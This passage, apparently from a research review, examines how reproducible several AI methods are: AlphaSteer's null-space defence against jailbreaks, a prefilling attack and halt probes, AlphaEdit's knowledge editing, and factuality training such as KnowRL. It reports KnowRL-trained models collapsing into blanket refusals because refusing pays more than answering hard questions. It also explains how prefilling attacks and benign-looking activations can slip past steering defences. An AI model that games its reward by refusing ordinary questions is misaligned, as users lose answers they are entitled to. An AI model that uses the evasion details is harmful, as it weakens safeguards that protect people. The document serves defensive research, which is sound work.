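This makes a stored build much easier to compare with a rebuilt one, because a team needs to compare only r with r and a with a. Two different projection matrices can produce nearly the same a if the harmful prompts stand out in directions that both matrices keep. The formula also shows that a second team with the product ΔP can run the original defence exactly but cannot recover P, because the product contains only one of many possible combinations of the null directions. Checking the choice of null directions requires P or the benign activations.

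Sheng and colleagues released their code, so another group can record activations and recompute the matrices. Researchers who use AlphaSteer as a baseline have to report whether they recomputed the matrices or loaded saved ones.

### Near-equal eigenvalues

Suppose a sample of benign prompts gives two small eigenvalues, 0.11 along a direction x and 0.10 along a perpendicular direction y, and the rule keeps only the direction with the smaller eigenvalue, which is y. A new sample gives 0.09 along x and 0.11 along y, so the rule keeps x. Neither eigenvalue changed by more than 0.02, but the new null direction is perpendicular to the old one.

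Sampling noise can easily produce changes of this size. If the components follow a normal distribution around zero, the standard error of an eigenvalue s is about s√(2/N). With 100 benign prompts, that is 0.016 for x and 0.014 for y, both larger than the gap of 0.01 between them. With 10,000 prompts, the errors shrink to about 0.0015 and the order would almost never flip. Sampling noise also creates a slight correlation between the two components. When the eigenvalues are this close, that correlation can turn the smallest eigenvector to any angle in the plane, so the rebuilt direction may be neither x nor y.

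Choosing directions by a threshold gives different results from keeping a fixed number. At a threshold of 0.12, both samples keep both directions, and P does not change. At 0.095, the first sample keeps neither direction and the second keeps x, so even the number of null directions changes.

The effect on the model depends on the harmful prompts. Suppose every harmful activation has a component of 3 along x and 0.2 along y, and the penalty β is negligible. If the rule keeps y, the regression has to multiply the y component by 5 to reach 1. Benign activations have a typical component of √0.10 ≈ 0.32 along y, so they are pushed by about 1.6 times the refusal vector, towards refusal for some prompts and away from it for others. If the rule keeps x, the multiplier is 1/3 and a typical benign prompt is pushed by only 0.1 times the refusal vector. Harmful prompts receive the same push in both cases.

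A rebuilt matrix could therefore reproduce the published attack success rate while making the model refuse far more harmless requests than with the original matrix. Because the regression is refitted to the harmful prompts for each P, tests that use only harmful prompts would not detect the change in null directions. The penalty β would reduce the effect by limiting the large multiplier, but it would also weaken the steering on harmful prompts.

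### The Davis–Kahan bound

The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result in matrix theory, limits how far the null directions can turn between samples. Let C and C' be the matrices from two benign samples, let E = C' − C be the difference between them, and let g = s₍k+1₎ − s_k be the gap in C between the smallest eigenvalue that the rule discards and the largest that it keeps. If P and P' both keep k directions, then in one common form

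‖P' − P‖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / g

Here ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector, and ‖P' − P‖ is the sine of the largest angle between the two sets of null directions. That sine is at most twice the size of the change between the samples, as measured by ‖E‖, divided by the gap at the cut-off.

In the example, the eigenvalues changed by −0.02 and +0.01, so ‖E‖ is 0.02. The gap is 0.01, so the bound is 4. Because a sine never exceeds 1, this bound doesn't limit how far the null direction can turn, and it turned by the full 90 degrees. If the gap had been 0.20 with the same sampling change, the bound would have been 0.2 and the null direction could have turned by at most 12 degrees.

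The theorem guarantees stability when the gap is large, but a small gap does not prove instability. With thousands of eigenvalues in a smooth sequence, the gap at almost any cut-off is tiny, so the bound will rarely be informative for a matrix of the size AlphaSteer uses. The left-hand side, ‖P' − P‖, also measures only the worst case. If P keeps 2,000 directions and a rebuild replaces 50 of them with perpendicular ones, ‖P' − P‖ is 1, the same as if it had replaced all 2,000. The average overlap, which is the trace of PP' divided by k, is 0.975 when 50 are replaced and better reflects how much has changed.

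Even that overlap is weak evidence about behaviour if the 50 exchanged directions happen to be the ones along which harmful prompts stand out. The most direct comparison is to compute a · h under both builds on a new set of harmful and benign prompts, which takes one forward pass per prompt and needs no judge.

### The number of benign prompts

A small benign sample is a problem even without near-ties, for the same reason that Venkatesh and Kurapath's 200 activations left most directions looking inert. With 40 benign prompts and 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,056 directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. P exactly cancels the 40 activations used to build it, so a test on the same 40 prompts would show no effect on harmless requests.

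P works less well on new benign prompts. If their activations varied equally across all dimensions, P would leave 4,056/4,096, or 99%, of a new activation's squared length. With 2,048 benign prompts in the sample, it would leave half. Real activations concentrate in far fewer directions, so P should work better than this, but a benign prompt on a subject missing from the sample can still differ from the others in a direction that P keeps. A rebuild from a smaller or narrower set of benign prompts than AlphaSteer used is an incomplete rerun, and its loss of utility is weak evidence about the published matrix.

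Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) object in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that AlphaSteer's regression learns on the order of d² parameters and so tends to overfit when data are scarce. For d = 4,096, that would be nearly 17 million parameters per layer. This count is right for an arbitrary matrix, but with a single refusal vector as the target, the regression fits only the 4,096 numbers in the vector *a*. Overfitting is therefore a much smaller problem than the size of the matrix suggests, but it remains a serious concern because many teams would use fewer than 4,096 harmful prompts.

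*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies null-space steering to models that take images as well as text, so an attack can arrive through the image. Its plots show harmful activations moving away from the benign region after steering. These plots are good evidence about new benign inputs only if the benign points shown were not also used to build the projection. The study supports the general idea more than it tests AlphaSteer, because it uses different models and data. It is also not fully independent of the AlphaSteer paper, since Junfeng Fang is an author of both.

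### The 50% and 82% failure rates

In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) reported results for AlphaSteer against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues it. With AlphaSteer in place on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 50% of the time in what Mitra calls the current environment and 82% of the time in the "paper" environment.

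Neither figure can now serve as evidence about AlphaSteer. In November 2026, Mitra added a note reporting errors in the evaluation code and stating that the paper's empirical results, including the prefilling finding, are unsupported. The rest of the paper is unchanged, so a reader who misses the note could still rely on the two figures in the abstract. The comparison is still instructive because its design could not have shown why the rates differed, even with correct code.

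Mitra used the same attack prompts in both environments and the same keyword judge, a rule that looks for telltale phrases. The only difference Mitra names is the version of *transformers*, the library that runs the models, which changed from 5.5.4 to 5.7.0. Mitra does not say whether both runs used the same AlphaSteer matrix files or whether the matrices were computed again under the newer library. Mitra suspects that defences like AlphaSteer are sensitive to small numerical differences between library versions, but did not identify a mechanism.

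The Mistral results cover 180 attack prompts of five kinds, including 40 prefilling attacks. The counts below are converted from rates.

| Defence on Mistral-7B | Successful attacks, version 5.5.4 | Successful attacks, version 5.7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 95 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 56 | 67 |
| CAST, which adds the vector only to suspicious prompts | 73 | 88 |
| AlphaSteer | 33 | 20 |

The undefended model is a useful control because it involves no stored or rebuilt artifact. Ten more attacks succeeded against it under the newer library, so something other than the steering matrices, perhaps the library or the faulty code, caused at least part of the change. With AlphaSteer, fewer attacks succeeded in the newer environment. Its failures on Mistral were all on prefilling attacks, of which 33 of 40 succeeded in the older environment and 20 in the newer one.

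On Llama, the success rate of prefilling fell only from 53% to 50% without a defence, but from 82% to 50% with AlphaSteer. Taken at face value, this suggests that the cause was either AlphaSteer's matrices or the way the library applied them. Separating the two would have taken four runs, with the matrices built under each version tested under both. The cause would have been the build if the rate depended on which matrices were used, or the environment if it depended on the version used for testing. Repeated builds under a single version would still have been needed to measure how much of the gap was ordinary variation between rebuilds.

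A coding error is the only possible explanation for the gap that has documentary support, but Mitra does not say in the note how much of the gap it accounts for. A changed environment and an undeclared change of matrices are also possible. Mitra did not test whether AlphaSteer is unstable.

Two further details make the original figures look fragile. When Mitra enlarged the prefilling set from 40 to 200 prompts, AlphaSteer's failure rate was 75% on both models, not 50%. Changing the prompts moved the result almost as far as the supposed change of environment. The keyword judge also counted some garbled text as a successful attack. When AlphaSteer was combined with another defence on Mistral, the keyword judge flagged 3 of 40 prefilling replies as harmful, but a language-model judge classified all three as gibberish. The phrases it looks for can come from the opening that the attacker supplied.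 If strong steering breaks the model's output, a library change that alters how often this happens could change the measured success rate without changing how readily the model helps. Mitra rescored the combined defences but not AlphaSteer alone.

### Whether Mitra tested AlphaSteer as published

Mitra steered all seven models at layer 14, citing AlphaSteer's published configuration for Mistral-7B, and did not search for a better layer on the others. The listed settings are λ = 1 and a penalty of 0.01, and the only contrast data are 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts. If P was also built from those 40 benign prompts, it had at least 4,056 apparent null directions on the two main models and gave little protection to new benign prompts.

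Results on other models also suggest a poor fit. On Qwen-2.5-7B, AlphaSteer blocked 80.0% of attacks, the same share that the model resisted with no defence, and on Gemma-2-9B it blocked slightly fewer than the undefended model. The steering may have used the wrong layer or strength for these models, or the code may be at fault. Even without the November note, these results would not be a fair measure of what Sheng and colleagues built.

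Mitra also made a theoretical argument, which the note exempts because it does not depend on the experiments. A defence that intervenes based on whether an activation looks benign at one layer will miss any attack whose activation looks benign there. In AlphaSteer's update, if h has no component in the null directions, then Ph = 0 and h' = h, whatever the refusal vector or strength. The argument is sound but does not show that prefilling produces such activations.

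The measurements are weak evidence that the prefilled opening switches off the correction. On Llama, adding the opening reduced the length of Ph in 89.5% of 1,000 pairs, but the average reduction was only 0.30 from a starting length of 7.42, or 4%, which is far too small to switch off the correction. On Mistral, the length rose by 7%. Length is also the wrong quantity to measure. If the matrix has a single refusal vector as its target, the correction depends only on a · h, and an attack could bring a · h to zero while leaving the length of Ph almost unchanged.

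### A shipped classifier that failed and a retrained one that worked

Mitra's paper also directly compares stored and rebuilt artifacts, though for probes rather than steering matrices. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Mitra trained one for each model to detect a prefilling attack from the first few tokens of the reply and halt the response, then compared the released probe weights with freshly trained ones.

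On five of the seven models, the released and retrained probes pointed in the same direction, with a cosine of 1.00, and halted the same share of attacks. On Mistral and Llama, only the retrained probes matched the paper's results. The released Mistral probe halted 12% of attacks and the retrained one 80%, compared with 82% in the paper. The released Llama probe halted 92% and the retrained one 82%, the same as in the paper.

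Mitra attributed the failures to changes in library versions, but the paper's details make this hard to accept. The paper lists *transformers* 5.5.4 as the current environment for this test but as the original environment for the AlphaSteer comparison. If both are right, the version did not change. Retraining was also highly repeatable, with five cosines of 1.00, so random variation is unlikely to explain the cosine of 0.21 between Mistral's two probes at the same layer. A simpler explanation would be that the released file came from different data, settings or code.

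The November note also covers the probe results, so Mitra's readers cannot tell from the halt rates whether a file was outdated or the environment had changed. They would need a record of which file and library versions produced each number, and the case shows why a team should keep one.

### AlphaSteer as a baseline in other studies

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compare their method, DSAS, with AlphaSteer. DSAS trains a classifier at each layer to estimate how much a token resembles undesired text, then scales an existing steering intervention by that estimate. Both methods pair a direction with a variable strength. The strength in DSAS always lies between 0 and 1, but AlphaSteer's strength, a · h, has no limit and can be negative, which pushes the model away from refusal. AlphaSteer can therefore push an unusual benign prompt much harder than it pushed any harmful prompt in the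 training set.

The DSAS paper claims that DSAS reduces toxic text more than AlphaSteer does and better preserves the model's other abilities. Reducing toxicity requires different examples of unwanted behaviour and a different target from refusing jailbreaks, so AlphaSteer needs new matrices for it. The comparison is therefore evidence about how well AlphaSteer's method transfers to a new purpose and to scarce data, and it doesn't contradict what Sheng and colleagues reported about refusal. It also comes from the developers of DSAS, who had more reason to tune their own system carefully.

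Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) stay closer to AlphaSteer's original purpose in *PatchBench*. They tested it alongside three other steering methods on four models from four providers. For each model, they used 50 harmful prompts that it had answered when undefended. They generated 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 benign neighbours. Five neighbours kept the prompt's structure but had a harmless purpose, and five reused its harmful words in a harmless context. The safety classifier WildGuard classified each response as a refusal or not.

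Across the methods, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, could stay almost unchanged while the steered models refused many of the benign neighbours. The example with two eigenvalues would predict this kind of damage from a badly chosen null direction. General knowledge questions resemble the ordinary prompts that P is meant to protect, so a good MMLU score is weak evidence that P was built well. Benign questions about weapons or hacking share much of their content with harmful prompts, so they are the first that a steered model will wrongly refuse if the benign sample contained nothing like them.

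The attack success rates in *AlphaSteer* and the refusal rates in *PatchBench* are not comparable, because Canesse and colleagues chose only prompts on which each model had already failed. They also tuned each method's settings on held-out data. Activations in different models have no common coordinates, so each model needs its own P and its own a. A result for a new model therefore tests the procedure on that model, not the matrices behind the published scores. If AlphaSteer did badly on a new model, the original matrices could still work as reported on the models they were made for.

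## AlphaEdit and a projection computed once

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changes individual facts stored in a language model's weights. One test edit makes a model place Lower Assam in Romania, a deliberately false claim that shows whether the edit worked. The difficulty is changing one fact without damaging the others. AlphaEdit uses the same null-space projection as AlphaSteer but applies it to changes in the weights instead of to activations. AlphaEdit isn't a safety method, but a later team ran its released code and also measured how editing affects refusals.

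### From a fact to a weight change

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a weight matrix W. Fang and colleagues, following earlier work, treat this matrix as a memory. Its input is a key k, which encodes a subject and a relation, such as Lower Assam and the country it lies in, and its output Wk is a value, which encodes the answer. To edit a fact, a program searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, then for a weight change Δ that maps the key to that value.

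Let K₁ hold the keys of the facts to change, V₁ their new values and K_p the keys of facts changed in earlier rounds. AlphaEdit minimises

|(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁|² + |ΔP|² + |ΔPK_p|²

and then replaces W with W + ΔP. This fits the new facts while penalising large changes and any disturbance of earlier edits. The projection matrix P comes from K₀, the keys of a sample of knowledge to preserve, typically 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. For any key k₀ with Pk₀ = 0,

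(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

so the edit leaves the output for that key unchanged.

Because the projection P does not depend on the facts being edited, Fang and colleagues compute it once per model and reuse it for every batch of edits. All 2,000 edits in a run therefore share any sampling error in P. The standard errors in their results include variation between facts but not variation between projections.

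### What the eigenvalue threshold protects

Like AlphaSteer, AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero, so P keeps every direction in which K₀K₀ᵀ has an eigenvalue of at most 0.01. If four directions have eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.02, 0.009 and 0.0001, edits can write freely to the last two but not to the first two. Yet the preserved keys are typically about two-thirds as large along the 0.009 direction as along the 0.02 direction, since √(0.009/0.02) ≈ 0.67.

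The guarantee for preserved facts is therefore approximate, and small components of their keys in many null directions can add up. If the eigenvalues are averages over the sample and 5,000 null directions have a mean eigenvalue of 0.001, preserved keys have an average squared length of 5 in the space that edits can change. A lower threshold would protect preserved facts better but leave less room for new ones.

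The effect of the threshold also depends on the matrix's scale. In the paper, K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over the sample, but programs often store the average. With 100,000 keys, a threshold of 0.01 on the sum corresponds to 0.0000001 on the average. Two teams using the same threshold could therefore protect very different sets of directions if one rebuilds P from the paper's formula and the other uses an averaged matrix.

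Fang and colleagues tested one kind of rebuild by computing P from a smaller sample. On Llama3-8B, with a tenth of the original sample, the success rate of edits on the CounterFact benchmark fell only from 98.90% to 95.21%. Specificity, the share of related but unedited facts for which the model still prefers the correct answer, fell from 67.88% to 56.12%. On GPT-J, specificity fell from 75.48% to 68.04%. A poor sample harms the knowledge around an edit more than the edit itself. Similarly, a badly built AlphaSteer matrix could block attacks while causing more refusals of harmless requests.

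The experiment varied the sample's size but did not compare several samples of the same size, so it does not measure the rebuild spread. Some of its values also look doubtful. On GPT2-XL, four of the six scores are identical to two decimals at 20% and 10% of the sample, which would be a surprising coincidence if the team had rebuilt P each time. The standard error formula used for AlphaSteer implies that a fresh sample of 100,000 keys would change each eigenvalue by only about 0.4%, so few directions would cross the threshold if the new sample came from the same source. Text from another source could change P much more.

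### Matching scores from the released code

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan reran the method with the official code, changing only what they needed to resolve dependency problems. They made 2,000 edits per model in batches of 100, as in the original study.

Efficacy on CounterFact is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. Generalisation applies the same test to rephrased prompts. The other two metrics, fluency and consistency, are computed from text that the model writes. Fluency measures how varied the word sequences are, and falls when the model repeats itself. Consistency is the cosine similarity between the weighted word counts of the model's text and those of a Wikipedia reference text about the new answer. Each cell below gives the published score, then the reproduced one.

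| CounterFact metric | Llama3-8B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 98.90 / 99.25 | 99.50 / 99.50 | 99.75 / 99.80 |
| Generalisation | 94.22 / 93.40 | 93.95 / 94.60 | 96.38 / 96.05 |
| Specificity | 67.88 / 68.96 | 66.39 / 66.05 | 75.48 / 75.70 |
| Fluency | 622.49 / 569.48 | 597.88 / 546.99 | 618.50 / 522.45 |
| Consistency | 32.40 / 3.44 | 39.38 / 2.57 | 42.08 / 15.44 |
| Consistency before editing | 24.14 / 3.55 | 31.88 / 2.89 | 29.74 / 14.90 |

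The metrics based on probabilities match closely. On Llama3-8B, efficacy differs by seven facts in 2,000. The unedited model's efficacy was 7.85% in the original and 7.80% in the reproduction, a difference of one fact, so the two runs probably used the same model and nearly the same facts.

On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, Llama3-8B's reproduced efficacy was 94.45%, compared with the published 94.47%. GPT2-XL's was 93.05%, compared with 94.81%, a gap four times the reproduced score's standard error. Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the results do not seem sensitive to minor variations in the experiment, but they report one run per setting and did not vary the projection.

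### The unexplained consistency scores

Most of the consistency gap existed before editing. On Llama3-8B, the unedited model scored 20.59 points below the published value, which is 71% of the 28.96-point gap after editing. The share is 79% on GPT2-XL and 56% on GPT-J. An unstable projection cannot explain this part of the gap, because unedited models do not use a projection.

Suresh and Hariharan suspected the official code's custom text-generation function, which processes prompts in batches and starts from the length of the shortest prompt. This may misalign the stored intermediate results for longer prompts and garble the output. When they switched to the standard library function and ran prompts one at a time, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the published ones. But the edited models' scores stayed low, and their text remained incoherent.

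They could not tell whether the remaining discrepancy came from the code or from damage done by the edits. Damage is possible because efficacy compares only two answers, and a model can rank them correctly while writing nonsense. But severe damage is less likely on Llama3-8B, which scored 0.61 on the knowledge test MMLU before editing and 0.62 after the same number of edits. They also mention that instruction-tuned models may stop early when the prompt is only a subject, but this cannot explain the low scores on GPT2-XL, which has no instruction tuning.

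A changed environment is another possible cause. Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaEdit* page reprints the official README, which specifies version 4.23.1 of the *transformers* library. That version dates from 2022, before the first Llama model, so running Llama3-8B almost certainly requires a newer one. Library updates can easily break a custom generation function that manages its own intermediate results. Suresh and Hariharan do not list the library versions they used or compare different versions, so a coding error and a changed environment both remain possible.

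### Stored or rebuilt statistics

Suresh and Hariharan do not say whether they loaded stored covariance statistics or recomputed them, and they do not mention loading a stored projection matrix. The README that Ecosyste.ms reprints offers a precomputed covariance matrix for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Bau Lab, which hosts the files for ROME, an earlier editing method, also provides precomputed covariance statistics. Using the official code unmodified could involve either loading the statistics or recomputing them.

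The matching 99.25% therefore comes from either the original sample or a single new build. Either way, it doesn't show how much efficacy or specificity varies across samples, so even a near-perfect match is little evidence of how a projection built from different text would perform.

The records for the consistency score are also incomplete. The score requires reference texts and word weights that make rare words count for more. Bau Lab distributes files of both kinds, but Suresh and Hariharan do not say whether their run downloaded them. A wrong or mismatched file could lower every score, including those of unedited models. However, a faulty file is unlikely to explain most of the difference from the published scores, because changing only the generation function brought the unedited models' scores closer to them. If Fang and colleagues' original generated texts were available, rescoring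 them with the second team's files would show whether the files lowered the scores, without running a model.

### Newer model families

Suresh and Hariharan also applied AlphaEdit to five models that the original study did not cover. As with AlphaSteer, each model needs its own projection. The table gives efficacy before and after 2,000 edits.

| Model | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 29.85 → 88.04 |
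| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 32.66 → 92.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 40.93 → 96.81 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 2.15 → 0.00 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 10.85 → 0.43 |

If Suresh and Hariharan computed new statistics for the Llama 3.2 and Qwen models, the results on those models are better evidence for the procedure than the match on Llama3-8B. The failures on Phi3 and Gemma2 are weaker evidence about the projection, because they had to choose the layers and other settings themselves. Even before editing, Phi3 assigned a slightly higher probability to "Berlin" than to "Paris" as the capital of France, so the test could hardly detect an edit. They suspect that Phi3's merged weight matrices caused the method to target the wrong place in the model, but did not confirm this.

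For Gemma2, they first fixed an evaluation error in which a marker added by the tokenizer shifted the position the code was reading. They attribute the remaining failure to a normalisation step after the feed-forward block, which rescales the edited output. This rescaling could explain why the edits fail to add new facts, but it does not break the projection's guarantee, because if the output for a preserved key is the same before normalisation, it is the same afterwards. The fall in specificity on ZsRE from 12.39% to 0.50% therefore needs another explanation, such as a poorly built projection or leaks through small eigenvalues.

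### From 3,000 to 10,000 edits

Fang and colleagues reported that general abilities remained stable after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan extended the test to 10,000 edits and found a decline after about 5,000, most clearly on Llama3-8B. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lower when there are false alarms or missed cases. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text.

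| Edits to Llama3-8B | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Not every model stayed stable up to 3,000 edits. Llama3.2-3B's MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits, and GPT2-XL's BoolQ score fell from 0.62 to 0.14 before recovering to 0.57 at 4,000.

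The CounterFact results are harder to interpret. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% on all four models tested, which is close to chance. At 10,000 edits, it rose to 97.83% on GPT-J and 69.35% on Llama3-8B, but Llama3-8B's other scores, which had been fairly high at 5,000 edits, collapsed. Suresh and Hariharan say that GPT-J's recovery may be an evaluation artifact. A measurement fault at 5,000 edits would explain both patterns, so the benchmark scores are better evidence of when the decline began.

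Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may fill up the null space. The projection P leaves a limited number of directions free, and every new fact has to share them with earlier edits. Small changes to preserved knowledge could also accumulate over 100 batches. Suresh and Hariharan do not report how many directions P kept, and they did not repeat the sequence with a second projection, so their results don't show whether the problem lies in the method or in the particular P they used.

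### Refusals on XSTest

The XSTest benchmark mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score varied between 0.70 and 0.84 over the first 5,000 edits, then dropped to 0.33 at 6,000 and stayed there. The other three models started at only 0.39 to 0.42 and also ended at 0.33. The evidence that editing damages working refusals therefore comes from one sequence of edits on one model.

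The repeated 0.33 probably means the models had stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of request. On an evenly split test, a model that treats every prompt the same way has an F1 of 0.67 for one class and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.33. Suresh and Hariharan read the convergence as a sign that this kind of ability may be less sensitive to editing, but scores already at the floor cannot show further damage from editing.

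The F1 score also doesn't show whether the model shifted toward refusing or answering. A model that refuses everything and one that answers everything would both score 0.33, but only the second would have a higher attack success rate. Suresh and Hariharan do not report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately, so their results show that Llama3-8B became worse at distinguishing the two, but not whether it became more likely to help with harmful requests.

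## Released checkpoints compared with retrained models

AlphaEdit's projection comes from one calculation over a sample of keys, whereas a checkpoint comes from hundreds or thousands of small weight updates. Each update depends on the examples the program drew and sometimes on answers the half-trained model generated. Two training runs can therefore differ in more ways than two projections can. A second team also has more settings to get wrong, which makes a gap between a released checkpoint and a retrained model harder to interpret.

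Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models using five methods meant to reduce false statements: FactAlign, KnowRL, FLAME, FactGRPO and FAITH. These methods rely on the same kinds of training as many safety methods, though they are not defences against harmful requests. For FactAlign and KnowRL, the team also tested checkpoints released by the developers. None of the five methods reproduced in full. The table shows the four methods with a published gain that can be compared directly with a result after retraining.

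| Method and measure | Published gain | Gain after retraining | What the retraining lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactAlign, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.64 | The general-domain training data |
| FLAME, share of supported claims in biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 | The original code and reward models |
| FactGRPO, share of supported claims in biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 | Nine tenths of the training steps |
| FAITH, precision on questions classed as known | +1.20 | +0.33 | Most of the reinforcement learning |

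Every retraining in the table was incomplete, and with one exception, the team trained each method only once per set-up. The gaps therefore cannot show how much each method's results vary between training runs.

### FactAlign with and without its general-domain data

FactAlign starts from a model that already follows instructions. The model writes long answers to factual questions, and an automated checker called SAFE splits each answer into single claims and searches for evidence on each one. An answer counts as desirable if its score exceeds the model's own average, and as undesirable otherwise. Training then makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable, using KTO, a method that needs only these two labels rather than ranked pairs. Another loss term does the same for single sentences. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle runs three times in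 all. FactAlign also trains on general-domain preference data, which are examples of better and worse answers to ordinary requests.

The score, F1@100, combines precision and recall. If an answer contains T claims and evidence supports S of them, then

P = S/T, R = min(1, S/100), F1@100 = 2PR/(P + R)

An answer with 30 supported claims out of 45 has a precision of 0.67 but a recall of only 0.30, so a model can raise its score by adding true claims as well as by dropping false ones.

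Amatya and colleagues first tested the released checkpoint against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model it was built from. An early comparison gave a gain of 2.72 points, but scoring one unchanged model twice had produced a difference of 1.51 points, with an interval from −2.05 to +5.04. They therefore scored both models on the same 190 prompts in one session, with the same search results. The paired gain was 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.15, so the checkpoint beat its base by more than the noise in the test. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. When the team replaced web search with a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2021, the gain was 3.13 points.

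The retrained model fell 2.64 points below its own baseline, from 0.428 to 0.401, compared with a published gain of 24.8 points. This gap does not show that the released checkpoint came from a lucky training run, because the two tests differ in other ways. The released checkpoint is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas the team retrained gemma-2b, a much smaller model. The retraining also left out the general-domain data, and it is unclear whether the developers released that data.

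FactAlign's original paper includes a version trained without the general-domain data, and its score fell from 61.74 to 61.33. The retrained model failed in the way the developers had already reported for training without this data, so an incomplete rerun is the best explanation. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the data mixture and not on the training objective alone. However, they did not train a version with the mixture, so they have not shown that it restores the gain.

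The two failures do not match exactly, since the interval for the retrained model's loss runs from −4.49 to −0.90, which excludes −0.41. Some of the mismatch may come from the test. The team used a version of the LongFact question set regenerated in 2026, which shifted absolute scores by about 19 points on identical weights. After a shift that large, published and reproduced scores cannot be compared directly, and differences between models may also change with the questions.

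The retrained model's answers give some idea of what went wrong. They became shorter, falling from 705 to 593 words on average, and fewer of them repeated a sentence three or more times. But they contained more claims per 100 words, and unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones. General-domain examples might have limited this increase, since they reward answers for something other than the number of claims. Training gemma-2b several times with the full mixture would show whether the general-domain data is essential and how much the result varies.

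### KnowRL and the collapse into refusals

KnowRL trains a model in two stages. In the first, called the cold start, the model imitates prepared examples of reasoning followed by an answer. The second is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that earn more reward than the others. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and an explicit refusal to answer earns 1. The model is also rewarded for using the right format and, when its answer is wrong, for true statements in its reasoning.

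The correctness term gives a model a reason to stop answering. If it answers correctly with probability p, its expected reward for trying is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This exceeds the 1 point for refusing only if p is greater than 2/3. On hard questions, refusing every time is the better policy.

Amatya and colleagues found that the released configuration differs from the paper. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001 and a rank of 256 for the adapter, the small set of extra weights that training changes. The rank sets the adapter's size. The released file has a learning rate ten times as high and a rank of 128. The team trained with both settings, with and without the cold start, and recorded how often the model refused during the last fifth of training.

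| | The paper's settings | The released settings |
|---|---|---|
| With the cold start | 0.2% | 98.4% |
| Without the cold start | 96.8% | 100.0% |

Only the full procedure with the paper's settings avoided the collapse. Each cell in the table is a single run, but the gap between 0.2% and more than 96% is far too large to attribute to an unlucky seed without other evidence that seeds can change results that much. The team names the learning rate as a cause. The adapter rank also changed, so the table shows that the released settings fail without showing which of the two changes is responsible.

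The team also found a coding error. The program passed the model's reasoning to the fact checker without its opening tag, which cut the number of facts the checker extracted from 11.8 to 5.3 per response and left two fifths of responses with none. Fixing the tag restored the extraction, but a run without the cold start still ended with 98.3% refusals. The error therefore did not cause the collapse, and the team could establish this only by repeating the run with that one change.

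The released checkpoint matched its published behaviour on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The published score rose from 1.92% to 4.56% with KnowRL, and the team measured a rise from 2.00% to 5.71% on 500 questions. But the score is the percentage of attempted questions that the model gets right, and it rose even though the number of correct answers fell. The original model refused 10.2% of the 500 questions and got 9 of the remaining 449 right (2.00%). The KnowRL checkpoint refused 93.0% and got 2 of the remaining 35 right (5.71%).

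The stored checkpoint was enough to expose this flaw, which lies in the metric, but not to show how the checkpoint came to refuse so often. The team's stable run refused almost none of its training questions, and the team reports no SimpleQA result for it. When the team applied KnowRL to another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals on SimpleQA rose only from 81.2% to 82.2%. The released checkpoint may have come from different settings, or the stable run may refuse much more often on SimpleQA than on its training questions. A log of the settings used to train the checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities.

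### Missing reward models and shortened training

FLAME released no code, checkpoints or reward models (the models that score answers during training). The method tries to avoid teaching a model facts it does not know. In the supervised stage, the model learns from its own earlier answers to factual questions rather than from human-written ones. In the next stage, a program compares pairs of answers by the share of their claims that evidence supports, and training favours the answer with the higher share.

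Amatya and colleagues rebuilt all of this for the 70-billion-parameter model of the original study. To rank answers, they judged helpfulness with their own supervised model and factual accuracy with a different fact checker. FLAME still produced more accurate biographies than ordinary training, with 54.2% of claims supported compared with 51.6%. The published figures were 47.9% and 42.3%, so the gain in the rebuilt version was about half as large.

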